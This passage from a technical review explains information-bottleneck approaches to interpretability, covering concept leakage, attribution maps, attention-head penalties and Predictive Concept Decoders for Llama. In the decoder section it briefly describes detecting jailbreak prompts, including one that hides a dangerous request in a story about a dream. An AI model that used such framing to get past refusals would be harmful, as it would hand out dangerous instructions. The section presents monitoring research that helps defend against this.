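| Full and near; everything else | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| All four scenes | 1 | 0.811 | 2 | 1 |

Galliamov and colleagues' objective adds the first two columns of numbers and subtracts β times the third. At β = 0.5, the value they used, the objective is 0.811 for the clean score in the first row and 1.061 for the leaky one in the second. The leaky score has the higher value at any β below 1. Above 1, the score in the third row has a higher value than the clean one, although it no longer determines whether the mug is full. No β puts the clean score ahead. If the penalty applies only to the last column, as in Almudévar and colleagues' method, the clean score is best at any penalty weight above 1. A trained network may not reach either optimum, so the measurements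 still matter.

Galliamov and colleagues derive two versions of the objective. One, IB_B, replaces the information terms with a bound that contains the usual prediction losses and a reward for entropy in the concept scores. In this bound, β only scales down the terms that involve concepts, so the objective no longer explicitly penalizes information about the input. Training was unstable at first, with 60.8 per cent accuracy on CUB. Accuracy rose to 72.6 per cent after the researchers stopped the entropy term from updating the image encoder.

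IB_E estimates I(X;C) directly. Each score is drawn from a Gaussian with a learned mean and standard deviation, so the program can calculate a sampled score's probability given its image. It estimates the score's overall probability from a random batch of training examples. The estimate of I(X;C) is the average difference between the logs of these two probabilities.

They applied both versions to several kinds of concept bottleneck model on CUB, AwA2 and aPY, a set of photographs in 32 varied classes. The table gives label accuracy in per cent for the standard model with soft scores and joint training.

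| Dataset | No penalty | IB_B | IB_E | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 91.9 |
| AwA2 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| aPY | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 86.6 |

The penalties improved every kind of model on CUB, but on AwA2 accuracy fell for four of seven models with IB_B and for three with IB_E. Longer training helped the standard model more than either penalty did. With 1,000 passes through the CUB data instead of 100, the standard model reached 79.5 per cent without a penalty and about 81 per cent with a penalty.

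Two existing scores measured leakage. The Oracle Impurity Score compares how well each learned concept score predicts all the annotated concepts with how well the true concepts predict one another. The Niche Impurity Score measures how well a classifier can predict a concept from the learned scores of unrelated concepts. For the standard model on CUB, the penalties cut the oracle score from 4.7 to 2.0 and the niche score, for which 50 means no leakage, from 66 to 62. Dropping the most useful half of the concepts raised the oracle score to 16.3 without a penalty and 13.3 with one, so the penalty offset only part of the leakage caused by the missing concepts.

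These scores can miss leakage like that in the mug example. The oracle score there would be zero, because fullness is the only annotated concept and the soft score predicts it perfectly. The extra bit about the laptop wouldn't affect the oracle score.

In the intervention tests, a program replaced groups of predicted concepts with the true ones in random order. On AwA2, accuracy averaged over all the corrections was 84.8 per cent without a penalty and about 92 with one. On CUB, it was 54.4 without a penalty and about 65 with one. The penalized CUB average is puzzling because it is below the 73 per cent those models had before any correction, yet Galliamov and colleagues report that they improved steadily with each correction.

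It isn't clear that compression explains the gains. For the standard model, the researchers estimated that I(X;C), the information the concepts carry about the input, was higher in the penalized versions than in the original. They argue that the original "over-compresses" by discarding useful features, while the penalty leads to selective compression. In IntCEM, another model, which represents each concept with vectors, the penalties lowered I(X;C) as intended. But varying β between 0.1 and 0.9 changed the standard model's accuracy on CUB by less than a percentage point, with no clear trend. The penalized versions also add noise to the concept scores, and no run included the noise without the penalty, so noise alone could account for some of the improvement.

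### Measuring what a trained network needs

Concept bottleneck models have to be built and trained as such, but most networks that people want to understand already exist. Gao and colleagues distinguish interpretability built into a model's design from explanations added to a finished model. Added explanations can have a fidelity gap, meaning a mismatch between the explanation and what the model computes.

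A bottleneck can also serve as a measuring instrument for finished models. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert noise into an image classifier and find out how much of each region it can do without. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, leaves the network's weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. Choose a layer where each activation still corresponds to a place in the image, and estimate the activations' means and variances.
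2. Replace each activation R with λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through.
3. Start with λ close to 1 everywhere. For the image in question, adjust the values of λ to minimize the classification loss plus β times a bound on the information that gets through.
4. Add up the bits at each location and enlarge the result into a map of the image.

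For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, the bound is 7.2 bits at the starting value of λ = 0.993, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, and zero at λ = 0. In one example, monkeys' faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree behind them got almost none.

Because the figures are upper bounds, a region with zero bits can't be necessary for the classification. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use such a region when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two dogs, either might be enough for the label "dog", so the map could assign zero bits to one of them even though the unmodified network uses both.

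They ran four tests on two standard networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16:

- They replaced the network's weights with random values, starting from the last layer. A map that depends on what the network learned should change, and theirs did. Maps from two older methods, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even when much of the network was random.
- They masked random parts of the image and checked whether the bits removed matched the drop in the network's score. Their method had the highest correlation once the mask covered more than 2 per cent of the image.
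- They removed image tiles from most to least important and then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. The method scored 0.582 on VGG-16, against 0.555 for the best alternative, and was about level with it on ResNet-50.
- They checked whether the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On ResNet-50, 62 per cent did, against 47 per cent for the best alternative.

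The tile test slightly favours the new method, because the researchers used it to choose their settings. The box test doesn't measure faithfulness. The researchers note that a network might recognize a locomotive by its tracks, in which case a faithful map would highlight the tracks and fail the test.

### A charge for passing information between patches

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) questions how faithful explanations are when they come from adding noise to a finished network, because the noise makes the network work under conditions it never met in training. He instead penalizes information during training. He studies the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them in parallel. Patches exchange information only through components called attention heads. His small network has 36 of them, with a variational bottleneck after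 each one, so the total penalty is β times the bits that all the heads add to all the patches.

Without attention, each patch contributes to the prediction independently, and the network classified 69.2 per cent of images correctly on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, compared with 78.2 per cent for the unmodified transformer. Allowing about one nat (1.4 bits) of information through attention for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points over the network without attention, and allowing about one nat per patch added roughly two more. With the bottlenecks in place but no penalty on information, accuracy was still up to one percentage point below the unmodified network's.

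The penalty switched off more heads as β increased. All 36 were active at β = 0.01, 14 at β = 1, four at β = 4, and only one at β = 10. That head sent most patches the same empty message and sent the rest essentially a single positive or negative number.

Murphy looked at the patches with the most extreme values and guessed that negative values marked patches in a repeated pattern. To check, he took 1,024 patches and pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of each elsewhere in its image. The value shifted further in the negative direction with more copies. One of the four heads at β = 4 responded the same way, but another he tested did not. Networks trained from two other random starting points also developed a head that responded to repetition at β = 10.

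This is strong evidence about what one head does, because it comes from changing the input and not only from looking at examples. But the network is less accurate than the one people would normally use. As the penalty on information falls and accuracy rises, more heads become active and their roles become harder to identify. Murphy describes the gap between the high-penalty and low-penalty regimes as wide.

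### A list of concepts as a channel

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train a model to explain the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token of Llama's input, an encoder reads the activations at one layer and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights, receives only these concepts and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many questions.

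The list limits how many concepts are active but not how many bits they convey. Choosing 16 items out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, before counting each concept's real-valued strength. Naming a token from the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes only 17 bits. The list can therefore carry far more information than the text, and nothing in the training penalizes using that capacity.

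The list of concepts restricts the decoder. The researchers tested whether the decoder could recognize that a prompt was about to trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. For one type of trick, removing the list and passing on the full activations more than tripled the success rate. For another, which hides the request in a story about a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts succeeded half the time, while questioning the model directly and using an existing decoder trained without a list each succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. When the question was about attributes of the user, such as gender or age, the list did little harm once the encoder had enough training.

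The list also lets a person check the decoder's answers against the concepts behind them. When the model refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time, and in 48 of 50 cases a concept described as legal or formal contexts was among the most active. But that description also covers full stops, which occur in nearly every text, so it would help to know how often the concept is active for harmless requests. A claim about arithmetic has better support. Llama sometimes answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90 per cent of such comparisons. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

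An automated system wrote the descriptions, and some may not be useful to a reader. In one example where the model represented its user as male, the descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Faithful to the model, or clear to a person

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and understandable if a person can draw correct conclusions from it. The leaky score for "full" is easy to read, but its name doesn't accurately describe what it encodes. The number sent by the attention head Murphy studied is part of the computation, but no one could interpret it until he ran his experiments with pasted patches.

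None of these studies tested people. Almudévar and colleagues call their representations more interpretable because the representations match the concept labels more closely. Galliamov and colleagues simulated a user correcting a concept by supplying the true label. Huang and colleagues describe their decoder as a "(very rough) proxy for the human". They used one language model to judge the decoder's answers and another to test the concept descriptions by predicting from them when a concept would be active. The clothing and reward-map studies, however, did ask participants to use what they saw.

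A test with people could also expose leakage that existing measures miss. Participants would see the robot's score for "full" and predict what it will do after someone removes the laptop. Anyone who trusted the concept's name would expect the robot's behavior to stay the same.
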